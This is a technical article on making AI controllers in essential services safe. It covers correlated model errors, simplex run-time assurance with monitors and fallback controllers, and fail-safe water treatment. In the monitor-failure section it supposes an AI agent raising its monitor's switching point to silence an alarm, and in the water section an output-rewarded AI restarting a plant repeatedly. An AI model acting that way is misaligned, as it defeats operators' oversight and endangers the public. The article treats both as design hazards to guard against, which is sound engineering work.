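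Redundant channels that run the same software can fail together, as they did on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 in June 1996. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its movement, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds after the countdown reached zero, a number in a calculation that had no use after lift-off became too large for the space the software had set aside for it. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to BTW Media's *Ariane 5 flight 501 software reuse validation accountability*. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) describes how the rocket, without guidance, swung its nozzles to their extreme position, veered off course and destroyed itself.

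Shutting down is a good response for one broken unit if a healthy one can take over, but here the second unit had the same flaw and received similar data. The British air traffic failure of 2023 followed the same pattern, with a backup that ran the same software as the main system. A redundant design therefore needs to specify what happens if every channel shuts itself down at once. EASA's landing rules, as quoted in a pilots' forum post titled *Alert Height*, call for special precautions against this.

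After the Ariane failure, ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advised that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. This suits a rocket, which cannot pause, but it is riskier in a plant because another controller may mistake a poor estimate for a good reading. A suspect unit that keeps sending data should at least mark the data as doubtful.

### Do several AI models count as separate channels?

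An operator might run three AI models and follow the majority. Operators could also ask language models to write several versions of a conventional control program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with this now that writing code is so cheap. Three versions used to cost about three times as much as one. Having several versions is useful only if their mistakes differ.

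Three copies of one model protect against a broken server. Voting among them can also remove some random errors, because a language model often gives different answers to the same question. Voting cannot remove a mistake the model makes every time.

Different models do better, but by less than their different names suggest. Researchers usually study this by checking how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did for many pairs. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of theirs, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more errors in common, so better models may not be more independent.

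When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

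Confidence does not reveal these shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model made the same mistake, each tended to repeat it over several runs, so asking again would not have exposed it. The study was exploratory and found few shared errors, and at least one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

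None of these studies tested models that were controlling a plant. Multiple-choice questions often include tempting wrong answers, which may make models look more alike than they would when setting a pump's speed, so operators should not use 87% as β in the voting formula. But the results, like those of Knight and Leveson's experiment, indicate that separate origins are weak evidence of separate errors. An operator should assume that AI models fail together until tests on the actual task suggest otherwise.

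*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a measure that an operator could adapt. The researchers run two models several times on each question and pair every run of one with every run of the other. They set aside the pairs in which both runs are correct, then calculate the share of the rest in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose model A is wrong in three of five runs and model B in two of five, always with the same wrong answer. Both runs are correct in 6 of the 25 pairs, which leaves 19. Both are wrong in 6 of those, so the score is 6/19, or about 32%. The researchers also compare such scores with those expected from the difficulty of the questions.

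An operator could run the same test on recorded incidents from the plant. The test can expose models that tend to fail together, but passing it does not prove that a pair is good. If two models never fail together in 50 independent trials, their true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

Voting suits AI controllers that adjust set-points better than agents that choose sequences of actions. Hitt and Mulcare describe two ways to judge whether channels agree, which are to require identical outputs or to allow differences up to a threshold. A threshold works for a number such as a chlorine dose, where the system can take the middle value, but not for a plan. To lower the pressure in a main, one model might open a valve while another slows a pump. Both plans could be safe on their own, but there is no middle value between them, and carrying out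 both might leave a district without water.

Even so, a second model can be useful as an alarm. If the two models recommend very different doses, at least one is probably wrong, and the plant can hold its last safe setting or call an operator. The operator learns much less when the models agree.

### What the channels have in common

Different kinds of sharing cause different failures, and each needs its own remedy:

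| What the channels share | How they fail together | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The same wrong output on the same input | A controller that works on a different principle |
| Training data | The same misconception in different models | Tests on the plant's own records and a check based on physics |
| Cloud hosting | All the channels go silent | At least one channel that runs on site |
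| A supplier | One faulty update or withdrawal affects them all | A channel the supplier cannot change or switch off |
| A sensor | Every channel acts on the same bad reading | A second sensor of a different type |

Shared hosting limits what redundancy can achieve. If a cloud data centre is unavailable 0.1% of the time, three models that run only there will also be unavailable at least 0.1% of the time, no matter how different they are. Shared dependencies may not be obvious from the suppliers' names, because two suppliers can rent space in the same data centre or build their products on the same underlying model. A buyer should ask each supplier where its model runs and which company trained it.

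When controllers stop responding, the failure is easy to detect and an on-site fallback can take over. Shared errors are more dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong. If two of three models make the same mistake, majority voting rejects the third model's correct output.

The most useful diversity therefore comes from channels that reach their answers in different ways. A simple calculation of how much water enters and leaves a tank can expose an impossible forecast from an AI model, and it doesn't depend on anything the model learned. A fixed limit in a local controller can block a dangerous dose regardless of why the AI ordered it. Knight and Leveson similarly observed that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than trusting separate teams to produce different designs by chance.

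### What redundancy cannot fix

Redundancy cannot correct an objective that is wrong in every channel. For example, three AI controllers from three suppliers might all be instructed to keep a town's pumping costs as low as possible. Electricity is cheap after midnight, so each controller lets the reservoir run down during the evening. If a large fire breaks out at eleven, the hydrants may run dry. A vote would find no fault, because all three controllers agreed and followed their instructions.

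Writing the instructions several times does not necessarily solve this. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used three specifications in three languages. One person had written them all, so they were independent only in their wording. An engineer who writes a separate prompt for each of three AI models has the same problem. In the reservoir example, a better protection would be to have someone else set a minimum water level and a local controller enforce it whatever the AI models recommend.

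## Falling back from the AI to a simpler controller

An operator can use an AI controller that nobody fully trusts if a simpler controller can take over before the AI causes harm. Engineers call this pairing the *simplex architecture*. It is one form of *run-time assurance*, the practice of checking a controller's commands while the plant runs instead of relying only on tests done beforehand. Timing the switch is difficult because it has to happen while the plant still looks healthy, so that the simpler controller has time to bring the plant back under control.

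The computer scientist Lui Sha described the approach in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", although *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to the late 1990s. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, summarized it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

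Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with a system that has two programs for sorting a list, a slow one that engineers have proved works and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The system always produces a correctly sorted list, however bad the fast program is. It lets the fast program reorder the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

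Commands to a plant are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular pump speed is correct. Sha proposes an easier check: whether the plant would still be within the range where the simple controller can stabilise it. If not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the command goes through, even though it may not be the best one.

### When the switch acts

The AI controller and the baseline controller both calculate commands from the plant's sensor readings. A *monitor* checks the state of the plant and the AI's proposals, and a switch determines whose command reaches the equipment. One cycle runs as follows:

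1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the plant after that command.
3. If the baseline controller could still recover from the predicted state, the switch passes on the AI's command.
4. If it could not, the switch sends the baseline controller's command instead.

A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety limit at that moment. An admissible state is also *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the plant within those limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because braking can't stop the car in time.

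In symbols, let x be the current state, u the AI's command, F(x, u) the state that follows and R the set of recoverable states. The switching rule is:

send u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise send the baseline controller's command.

If the plant starts in R, it stays there, because the rule allows an AI command only if it leads to another state in R, and engineers define R so that baseline commands do too. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the AI works, so an operator can replace the AI without repeating the proof. The proof still depends on F, the engineers' model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real plant differs significantly from that model.

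A real monitor takes readings at intervals, and the plant keeps changing between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for this. Engineers multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of a time step, and set the monitor to switch to the simpler controller when the state comes within that distance of the edge of R.

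F-16 fighters carry a run-time assurance system that protects against crashes into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system predicted the collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller here was a person, but the method would be the same for an AI.

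The architecture also restricts the AI during normal operation. Sha reports that the Boeing 777's secondary control software is based on control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The newer, more complex software should therefore fly the aircraft only in conditions that the older control laws could handle. Likewise, an AI controller has to keep the plant in conditions that its baseline controller can handle, even if it could run the plant more cheaply in others.

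### A vaccine store that must stay below 8 °C

In this invented example, an AI controls the cooling of a vaccine store whose temperature must stay below 8 °C, and an ordinary thermostat is the baseline controller. If the AI goes wrong, it can let the store warm by at most 0.1 °C a minute. Detecting the problem and switching to the thermostat takes 5 minutes. The thermostat then needs 10 minutes to stop the warming, because the compressor has to start and the cold air has to circulate. During those 10 minutes, the store warms by 0.05 °C a minute on average.

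The total warming to allow for is

5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 °C,

so the switch must act at 8 − 1 = 7 °C, meaning that the 5 minutes start when the store reaches that temperature.

| Minutes since the fault began | Event | Store that began at 7 °C | Store that began at 7.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI starts to let the store warm | 7.0 °C | 7.5 °C |
| 5 | The thermostat takes over | 7.5 °C | 8.0 °C |
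| 15 | The warming stops | 8.0 °C | 8.5 °C |

If the AI holds the store at 7.5 °C to save electricity, the temperature is admissible but not recoverable, in the terms used above. If the AI failed, the store would reach 8 °C just as the thermostat took over, and would keep warming for another 10 minutes. An alarm set at 8 °C would not reveal this lack of margin beforehand, because the temperature is steady and within the limit.

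Even a switching point of 7 °C leaves no margin for error, because the temperature then peaks at exactly 8 °C. If the thermometer can read 0.3 °C too low, the switching point has to drop to 6.7 °C.

An operator who wants to run the store warmer has to shorten one of the delays. Cutting the detection and switching time to 1 minute would raise the switching point to 7.4 °C. A stronger compressor that halved the thermostat's recovery time to 5 minutes would raise it to 7.25 °C. Both changes together would raise it to 7.65 °C, and the AI could then safely hold the store at 7.5 °C if the thermometer were accurate enough.

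A fixed switching point is set for the worst case, even when conditions are milder. A monitor can instead simulate how the baseline controller would recover from current conditions, and switch at the last moment when recovery would still work. If, on a cold night, the store could warm by only 0.04 °C a minute before the thermostat took over and 0.02 °C a minute afterwards, the monitor could wait until 7.6 °C. Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulation handles changing conditions better, but that its predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they reach. They could also be wrong if someone leaves the door open. For a process as simple as a cold store, a fixed point is easier to check and probably worth the extra electricity.

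### What replaces the AI's commands

Once the switch has removed the AI, the equipment still needs a command from somewhere. The common options differ a great deal, even in the vaccine store:

| Fallback output | In the vaccine store | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The compressor keeps its last speed | The process is steady and the last command was sound | The last command may be the problem |
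| Use a preset value | The compressor runs at full speed | One setting is safe in all conditions | Full cooling may freeze the vaccines |
| Use a conventional control loop | The thermostat regulates the compressor | The service must continue for hours or days | The loop may be badly tuned |
| Shut down | The compressor stops | The function passes the buffer-time test | The store starts to warm at once |

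Holding the AI's last command avoids a sudden change and is reasonable for a few minutes if the link to the AI drops during steady operation. It is dangerous if the command was supposed to be brief. For example, if the AI had just turned the compressor off for a short pause, holding that command could warm the store from 7 °C to 8 °C in 10 minutes.

Holding the last command is also dangerous where a small imbalance accumulates. If a pump delivers 100 litres a second to a tank while customers draw 80, the tank gains 20 litres a second and fills 72,000 litres of spare capacity in an hour. If the monitor removed the AI because of a bad command, holding that command defeats the purpose of the switch.

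The baseline controller also needs its own set-point, say 5 °C, stored where the AI can't change it. A thermostat that inherits a target of 7.5 °C from the AI will keep the store at that temperature.

A preset value works only if engineers can find one that is safe in every condition. In the store, full cooling prevents overheating but can cause freezing, which ruins many vaccines. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine a related method from self-driving cars, which uses a worst-case value when the AI is too uncertain about an estimate, such as how well the tyres grip the road. They point out that the method fails when the AI is wrong but reports high confidence.

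When a system cannot be shut down, it can fall back to a safe repeating pattern. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a fixed-wing aircraft flying in circles. Some plants can similarly recirculate their product until staff fix the problem.

For a service that must keep running, the best fallback is usually a conventional control loop with its own preset target. Unlike a fixed command, it responds to changing conditions, and it gives staff time to decide whether to restore the AI or switch to manual operation.

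### Implementations and tests

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known early example. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings to human operators, and by 2018 an AI controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the actions that it predicted would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It discarded any action it had low confidence in. The local control system checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

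If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, making the transfer gradual to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch from AI control to conventional on-site rules at any time.

The improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range, which limited the savings. These are Google's own figures, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system fell back or how long a transfer took. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's earlier claim that the 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

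Later projects have kept conventional controllers underneath the AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials from 2022 in two commercial buildings, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies. The AI used reinforcement learning, a method that improves a controller by rewarding good results. It set targets for the existing controllers and handed control back to the building's normal operating sequence when it had no safe action available. The survey considers the trials good evidence for this kind of cooling control, but stresses that they were two experiments, not a lasting rollout.

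*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites energy savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a learned controller in a working data centre. Such savings are a reason to install an AI, but they are little evidence of whether its fallback works.

There is some evidence that enforcing safety outside the AI is better than relying on its training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate existing operation. A separate step then corrected its unsafe commands. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that had learned only from penalties for breaking them, and it still saved a substantial amount of power. Some of the benefit may have come from the imitation rather than the correction.

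To find out how much a safety check contributes, an operator needs to test the same AI with and without it. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) sets up this comparison for a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. The four arrangements are:

- simple control loops with fixed targets;
- a more advanced conventional controller, which plans ahead using a model of the column;
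- an AI agent that chooses targets for that advanced controller;
- the same agent with a safety gate that checks its proposals.

All four run through the same scenarios, so any difference between the last two comes from the gate. Comparing the agent with the advanced controller alone also shows whether the AI is worth having. At the column's normal operating point, the advanced controller beat the simple loops in all five comparisons without any AI. An operator who compares an AI only with an old, simple controller may therefore credit the AI with savings that better conventional control would also deliver.

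*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies Sha's design to machines that follow a planned path, with a learned controller for performance and a conventional one for safety. For data centres, *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes moving gradually from simulation to live use. After tests with real hardware, the AI would run in "shadow mode", in which it calculates commands from live data, but the system only records them and compares them with the existing controller's. Shadow mode can safely reveal bad commands, but it cannot test the switch between controllers because the existing controller stays in charge throughout. An operator therefore also needs to practise the handover, ideally during a quiet period with staff standing by.

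### What nine agencies ask for

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, ask operators to give every process that uses AI a way to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators could revert when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They should also update their existing safety and incident procedures to include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

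CISA tells operators to list the AI and the components that rely on it, which helps prevent a bypass of the AI from unexpectedly disabling something else. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which of them moved a valve. Contracts with suppliers should state when the operator can disable AI features, and the operator should control that decision.

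CISA does not give numerical values for these thresholds or a maximum time for switching. That is understandable, because safe states differ between sectors and a number that suits a cold store would be useless for a power station. But the guidance also has no method for calculating a threshold, and it doesn't specify how long the fallback must be able to run. An operator has to fill these gaps, as in this example for the vaccine store:

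| What CISA asks for | What the operator must decide | Possible answer for the vaccine store |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for reverting | Its value, and where to measure it | 7 °C at the warmest point, minus the thermometer's error |
| A return to non-AI control | How quickly it must work | Thermostat in charge within 5 minutes, warming stopped within 15 |
| A way to bypass the AI | Who can use it, and from where | Any trained member of staff, with a switch in the building |
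| A working fallback | How long it must last | Until staff have repaired or replaced the AI, even if that takes weeks |

The guidance is also voluntary. Its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing legal duties. A regulator that wants an essential service to have a tested fallback has to require one through a licence or regulation, and a buyer can require one in a contract.

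### How the fallback can fail

A monitor detects only the dangers its limits cover. In the vaccine store, the AI might direct cold air towards the thermometer while a far corner warms to 9 °C. Each command would look ordinary, and the monitor would keep reading 5 °C.

A more sophisticated monitor may not solve the problem. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learning models, so the operator has two models to verify instead of one. They also doubt whether anyone can show that a monitor detects every AI failure in all operating conditions, as aviation's development rules would require. In the store, a second thermometer in the warmest corner would be cheaper and more useful. It should feed the monitor directly so that the AI cannot alter its readings.

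The AI must not be able to alter the monitor either. Sha lists this kind of protection among the properties that engineers must verify, along with the simple controller's ability to run on time and work correctly despite faults elsewhere. It is especially important when the AI is an agent built on a language model, which may have permission to edit a plant's settings. If the agent could raise the switching point from 7 °C to 8 °C, perhaps to silence an alarm, the monitor would keep running but no longer protect anything. The switching point should therefore be stored in a local controller that the AI cannot write to.

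If the AI regains control as soon as the store cools below 7 °C, it may let the store warm again at once, and control will switch back and forth every few minutes. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter" and note that it can wear out equipment. A gap between the two switching temperatures reduces it. Suppose the thermostat takes over at 7 °C and cools the store by 0.05 °C a minute, and the AI regains control only at 6 °C. The cooling takes at least 20 minutes. If the store then takes at least 10 minutes to warm back to 7 °C, a full cycle lasts at least half an hour.

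The operator can also make the switch one-way. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. The paper proposes a way to return control to the AI and retrain it after its mistakes, with an artificial pancreas among the test cases. An artificial pancreas has a good reason to resume normal control quickly. For most essential services, a one-way switch seems a better default, because a plant that stays on its baseline controller usually loses only some efficiency, and a retrained AI is a new controller that still needs testing. A reasonable compromise is to allow one automatic return a day and require an engineer's approval for any more.

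Another method avoids switching by changing an unsafe command as little as possible. If u_AI is the AI's command, the system sends the safe command u that minimises (u − u_AI)². For example, if the AI sets the compressor to 20% and the store needs at least 45%, the compressor runs at 45%. Hobbs and colleagues find that this gives smoother control but is more complex and needs more computing. The disadvantage for a plant is that a faulty AI keeps control within the safety limits. The operator should still remove the AI if the system has to correct it often.

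Operators may turn off a monitor that intervenes too readily. During development of the F-16's system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The engineers had asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A vaccine store has the same problem if the AI aims for 6.9 °C, because the monitor will switch to the simpler controller every time someone opens the door. Capping the AI's target at 6 °C would prevent most of these interruptions without weakening the monitor.

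The baseline controller can also become unsuitable as the plant changes. The simple loops in the distillation benchmark are tuned for one operating point, and the researchers did not expect them to work well when the flow into the column rose or fell by 20%. This problem can go unnoticed for years while an AI is in control, because the AI may adapt to new equipment or higher demand while the unused baseline controller keeps its old settings.

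Suppose the vaccine store gets new shelves that block the airflow, and the thermostat now needs 25 minutes to stop the warming instead of 10. The warming to allow for becomes 0.5 + 25 × 0.05 = 1.75 °C, so the switch should act at 6.25 °C. If it still acts at 7 °C, the store could reach 8.75 °C, even though the AI, the monitor and the thermostat all work as designed.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. In this design, the baseline controller keeps proposing recovery plans, and the monitor tests each one. If a new plan fails, the system can still follow the last plan that passed. But the test uses a model of the plant, and if nobody has added the new shelves to the model, a plan that no longer works may pass.

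The most direct check is for staff to run the store on its thermostat for a few hours every month, and after any change to the building or its equipment, and time how long the thermostat takes to stop the warming. If it takes longer than before, they should lower the switching point before giving control back to the AI.

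## Water treatment: stop the plant, keep the taps running

A waterworks can stop treating water without cutting off its customers, because its tanks and reservoirs hold treated water. So for most treatment faults that a simpler controller cannot handle, the right default is to stop the plant and use stored water to keep the network under pressure. This protects people only while the stored water lasts, and only if the plant stops before unsafe water reaches the tanks.

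### From the intake to the tap

A plant that treats river or lake water draws it in through an intake, and a dosing pump adds a *coagulant*, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. Many of the clumps sink in a settling basin, and filters, often beds of sand, catch most of the rest. Chlorine or ultraviolet (UV) light then kills or disables the remaining germs. Pumps send the treated water into the network, where tanks on high ground help maintain pressure.

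Each step relies on the one before. A filter lets more germs through if the coagulant dose was wrong, and chlorine works less well in cloudy water. Chlorine hardly affects the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, so a plant that disinfects only with chlorine depends on its coagulant and filters to remove it.

| Function | Default if the AI controller fails | If that fallback fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Local control of the flow | Close the intake |
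| Coagulant dosing | A tested dose, in proportion to the flow | Stop the plant |
| Filtration | Local control of each filter | Close the filter outlets |
| Disinfection | A conventional control loop with its own target | Stop the flow |
| Treated-water pumping | Local control by pressure or tank level | Start a standby pump |
| Network pressure | Supply from storage | Ration water, but keep the mains full |

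The first four functions should fail safe once their fallbacks run out. Pumping should be fail-operational if any one pump is lost, and network pressure should be fail-degraded at worst.

Conventional design rules already provide most of these fallbacks. The best-known American set is the Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), usually called the Ten States Standards. Chemical feeders must dose in proportion to the flow, staff must be able to override automatic controls by hand, and essential feeders must have a standby. If any one pump is out of service, the others must still meet the maximum demand.

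Even a pump that should keep running must sometimes stop. A booster pump, which raises the pressure partway along the network, can lower the pressure in the pipe behind it so much that dirty water leaks in. The standards therefore normally require an automatic control that keeps at least 20 psi (140 kPa) on the pump's inlet side. An AI that raises pressure in one district should not be able to override this control.

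### Too little treatment, too much, or no water

Under-treated water can make people across a city ill before anyone realises. In the spring of 1993, *Cryptosporidium* passed through one of Milwaukee's two treatment plants. William Mac Kenzie and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1994 that 403,000 people had diarrhoea as a result. A later study of death certificates linked the outbreak to more than 50 deaths, mostly of people with AIDS.

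The treated water became noticeably cloudier from 23 March, but the city did not tell people to boil it until 7 April, and it closed the plant two days later. People usually fall ill about a week after swallowing the parasite, so cloudiness, or *turbidity*, is a much faster warning of a treatment failure than the number of patients. The plant's treated water reached 1.7 turbidity units, while the Ten States Standards now mention a goal of below 0.1. But staff were not using the plant's continuous turbidity monitors and checked only every eight hours. An automatic stop on high turbidity would have prevented much of the harm, and it would have caused only modest disruption because the other plant could supply the whole area.

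An overdose of a chemical usually takes effect faster than an underdose. Water with far too much chlorine smells and stings, so customers may complain within hours, while a large overdose of a caustic chemical can burn people immediately. An overdose tends to travel through the pipes as a concentrated slug, so it may affect a few streets rather than a whole city.

Some old-fashioned equipment rules limit an overdose regardless of what an AI orders. Under the Ten States Standards, a feeder with a single adjustment mechanism must not run below 20% of its range, so even at full speed it can deliver at most five times the intended dose. The small day tank that supplies it should hold no more than 30 hours' supply, which would run out in six hours at five times the normal rate. The standards also bar automatic refilling unless the regulator allows it, so a person has to come and check the tank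 before the overdose can continue. Six hours is still far too long for people to be drinking the overdosed water, so the plant also needs a chemical alarm that stops the flow.

When a water system loses pressure, hydrants and toilets immediately stop working, and hospitals have to find water elsewhere. The loss of pressure can also cause illness later, because dirty groundwater can then enter leaking pipes. Even after the pumps restart, the emergency continues while staff flush the pipes and test the water.

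### Where the valves and pumps come to rest

To make a plant fail safe, engineers have to choose what each valve and pump does when it loses power or its control signal. A valve can *fail closed*, *fail open* or stay where it is. The filter outlets should fail closed so that untreated or badly filtered water cannot reach the storage tanks. The intake should close too, or water will back up behind the filters. A valve between a storage tank and the town should normally stay open, so that water can keep flowing to people by gravity.

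UV treatment is a simple case because the lamps do nothing without electricity. The Ten States Standards require the shutdown valves around a UV unit to stay closed whenever the unit has no power. Chemical feeders are more complicated because the feeder and the water flow must each stop when the other does. If the feeder kept running after the water stopped, chemical would collect in the pipe and reach customers as a slug after the restart. The controls for the feeder and the water flow therefore need a direct electrical link that works without the AI.

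A motor-driven valve usually stays where it is when the power fails, so it needs a battery or other stored energy to close. A spring can close a valve without electricity. With either method, a large valve should close gradually to avoid a pressure surge.

The water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia, had motorised valves and batteries that did not work. It lost power at about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, during a winter storm. According to the Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), the switch that should have connected a second power supply also failed, leaving the plant without power for about 1 hour 20 minutes. The pumps that emptied the underground tank below the filters stopped, but water kept flowing into it by gravity.

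The battery units that should have closed the valves at the filter outlets failed, and the tank overflowed into rooms full of pumps and electrical equipment. Staff couldn't close the valves by hand because the area around them was flooding. Some of the plant's control computers also lost their connection, and operators had incorrect data until midnight.

The city told people to boil their water at about 4:30 p.m., nearly 11 hours after the power failed. The notice covered about 230,000 Richmond residents, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025). Davison (2025), in a summary for WaterISAC, the water industry's security network, reports that customers throughout the service area lost water. Normal production resumed on 9 January, and the city lifted the notice on 11 January.

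An 80-minute power cut turned into a five-day emergency because the pumps stopped in their safe position but the filters kept running. The Virginia Department of Health report blames the city's failure to test the battery system, which was not on the maintenance schedule. Staff had known for decades that the tank could overflow and had worked around it. Construction had also reduced the capacity of one of the city's reservoirs, so there was less stored water to cover the failure.

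This was a failure of ordinary equipment, but a plant that switches off its AI would depend on the same valves. The repairs recommended in the City of Richmond's *2025 Water Crisis* (2025) are good models for any plant:

- filter outlet valves that go to the closed position on failure;
- two battery units in each plant, each able to run for at least an hour and close all the valves;
- a target flow of zero through the filters whenever the control system is running on battery power;
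- floats in the underground tank that close the valves when the water gets too high, overriding any other command;
- switches that operators can reach safely during a minor flood.

The floats are the most useful addition for an AI-controlled plant. A float responds directly to the water level, so it works whether a person, a conventional computer or a language model left the valve open.

### The Ten States policy and its local versions

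The Ten States Standards include a policy on surface-water plants that run with nobody on site. The board first adopted it in 1997, long before AI agents, but its main rules suit them well:

- The plant must shut down automatically on every major alarm. On a minor alarm, the control system may make adjustments and carry on.
- After a major alarm, the plant must not restart automatically.
- Staff must be able to operate all the equipment and every process manually.
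- A certified operator must always be on standby, able to control the plant remotely and close enough to reach it in a reasonable time.
- The network must have enough treated water in storage to meet demand and disinfection requirements during the interruption.

A certified operator must also visit every day, and staff must check the communication and control systems at least weekly. Before leaving the plant unattended, its owner must run the automation for at least six months with an operator on duty. During this trial, staff test every critical component, which would probably have exposed Richmond's dead batteries.

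The ban on automatic restarts matters because restarting is risky. A filter can release trapped particles when the flow returns, and UV lamps need time to warm up. The original fault may also remain. An AI rewarded for output might restart a plant repeatedly, sending a little poorly treated water into storage each time, so the AI should have no access to the restart command.

Under the policy, the engineers propose which alarms count as major. Losing the AI need not count as a major alarm if a baseline controller has taken over and the water is still within its limits. If it always did, every broken internet connection would shut down the plant. High turbidity or a chlorine reading outside its limits should always be a major alarm, whichever controller is running the plant.

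These details come from the 2012 edition. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition as current, so a designer should check the policy's wording there. The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment based much of its *Design Criteria for Potable Water Systems* (2022) on the 2018 edition, although Colorado is outside the board. The standards are a guide, and each state decides what to make compulsory.

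Wisconsin and Illinois both belong to the board, but their rules differ from the policy and from each other. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* allows remote operation if an engineering analysis shows that the network has enough storage to give staff time to respond and fix a problem, which is in effect a buffer-time test. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* is much shorter and covers only stopping and starting.

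| Subject | Ten States policy, 2012 | Wisconsin section | Illinois section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | Required on major alarms | No requirement | Allowed if the restart is manual |
| Automatic restart | Banned after a major alarm | No rule | Allowed only for protected groundwater plants |
| Manual control | Required for all equipment and processes | Required for all operations | No rule |
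| Standby operator and daily visits | Required | Required if the plant treats acute contaminants | No rule |
| Storage | Must cover the interruption | Must allow time to respond and fix the problem | No rule |
| Six-month trial | Required | Required for surface water | No rule |

Acute contaminants are those that can make people ill after a short exposure. Illinois's exception for groundwater makes sense because well water usually changes little from day to day, and the exception applies only where nothing can contaminate the water during treatment. A river can turn muddy while a plant is stopped, so the chemical dose that worked before the shutdown may be wrong afterwards.

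For a plant with an AI controller, the Ten States rule on shutdown is safer than relying on alarms and storage alone. Storage protects people from an interruption but not from bad water, which flows into the same tanks until somebody closes a valve. A plant that makes 40 million litres a day would add about 1.7 million litres of bad water for every hour the standby operator took to respond. The operator might then have to discard the stored water too, when the town needed it.

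### A town with six hours of water

Suppose a town uses 40 million litres of water a day, and its tanks hold 10 million litres beyond the reserves kept for fires and disinfection.

The disinfection reserve exists because chlorine needs time to work. Engineers multiply the chlorine concentration by the contact time to get a value called *CT*. One milligram per litre for 30 minutes gives a CT of 30. If a falling tank level cuts the contact time to 15 minutes, the operator needs 2 milligrams per litre to get the same CT.

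At normal demand, the usable water lasts

10 ÷ 40 × 24 = 6 hours.

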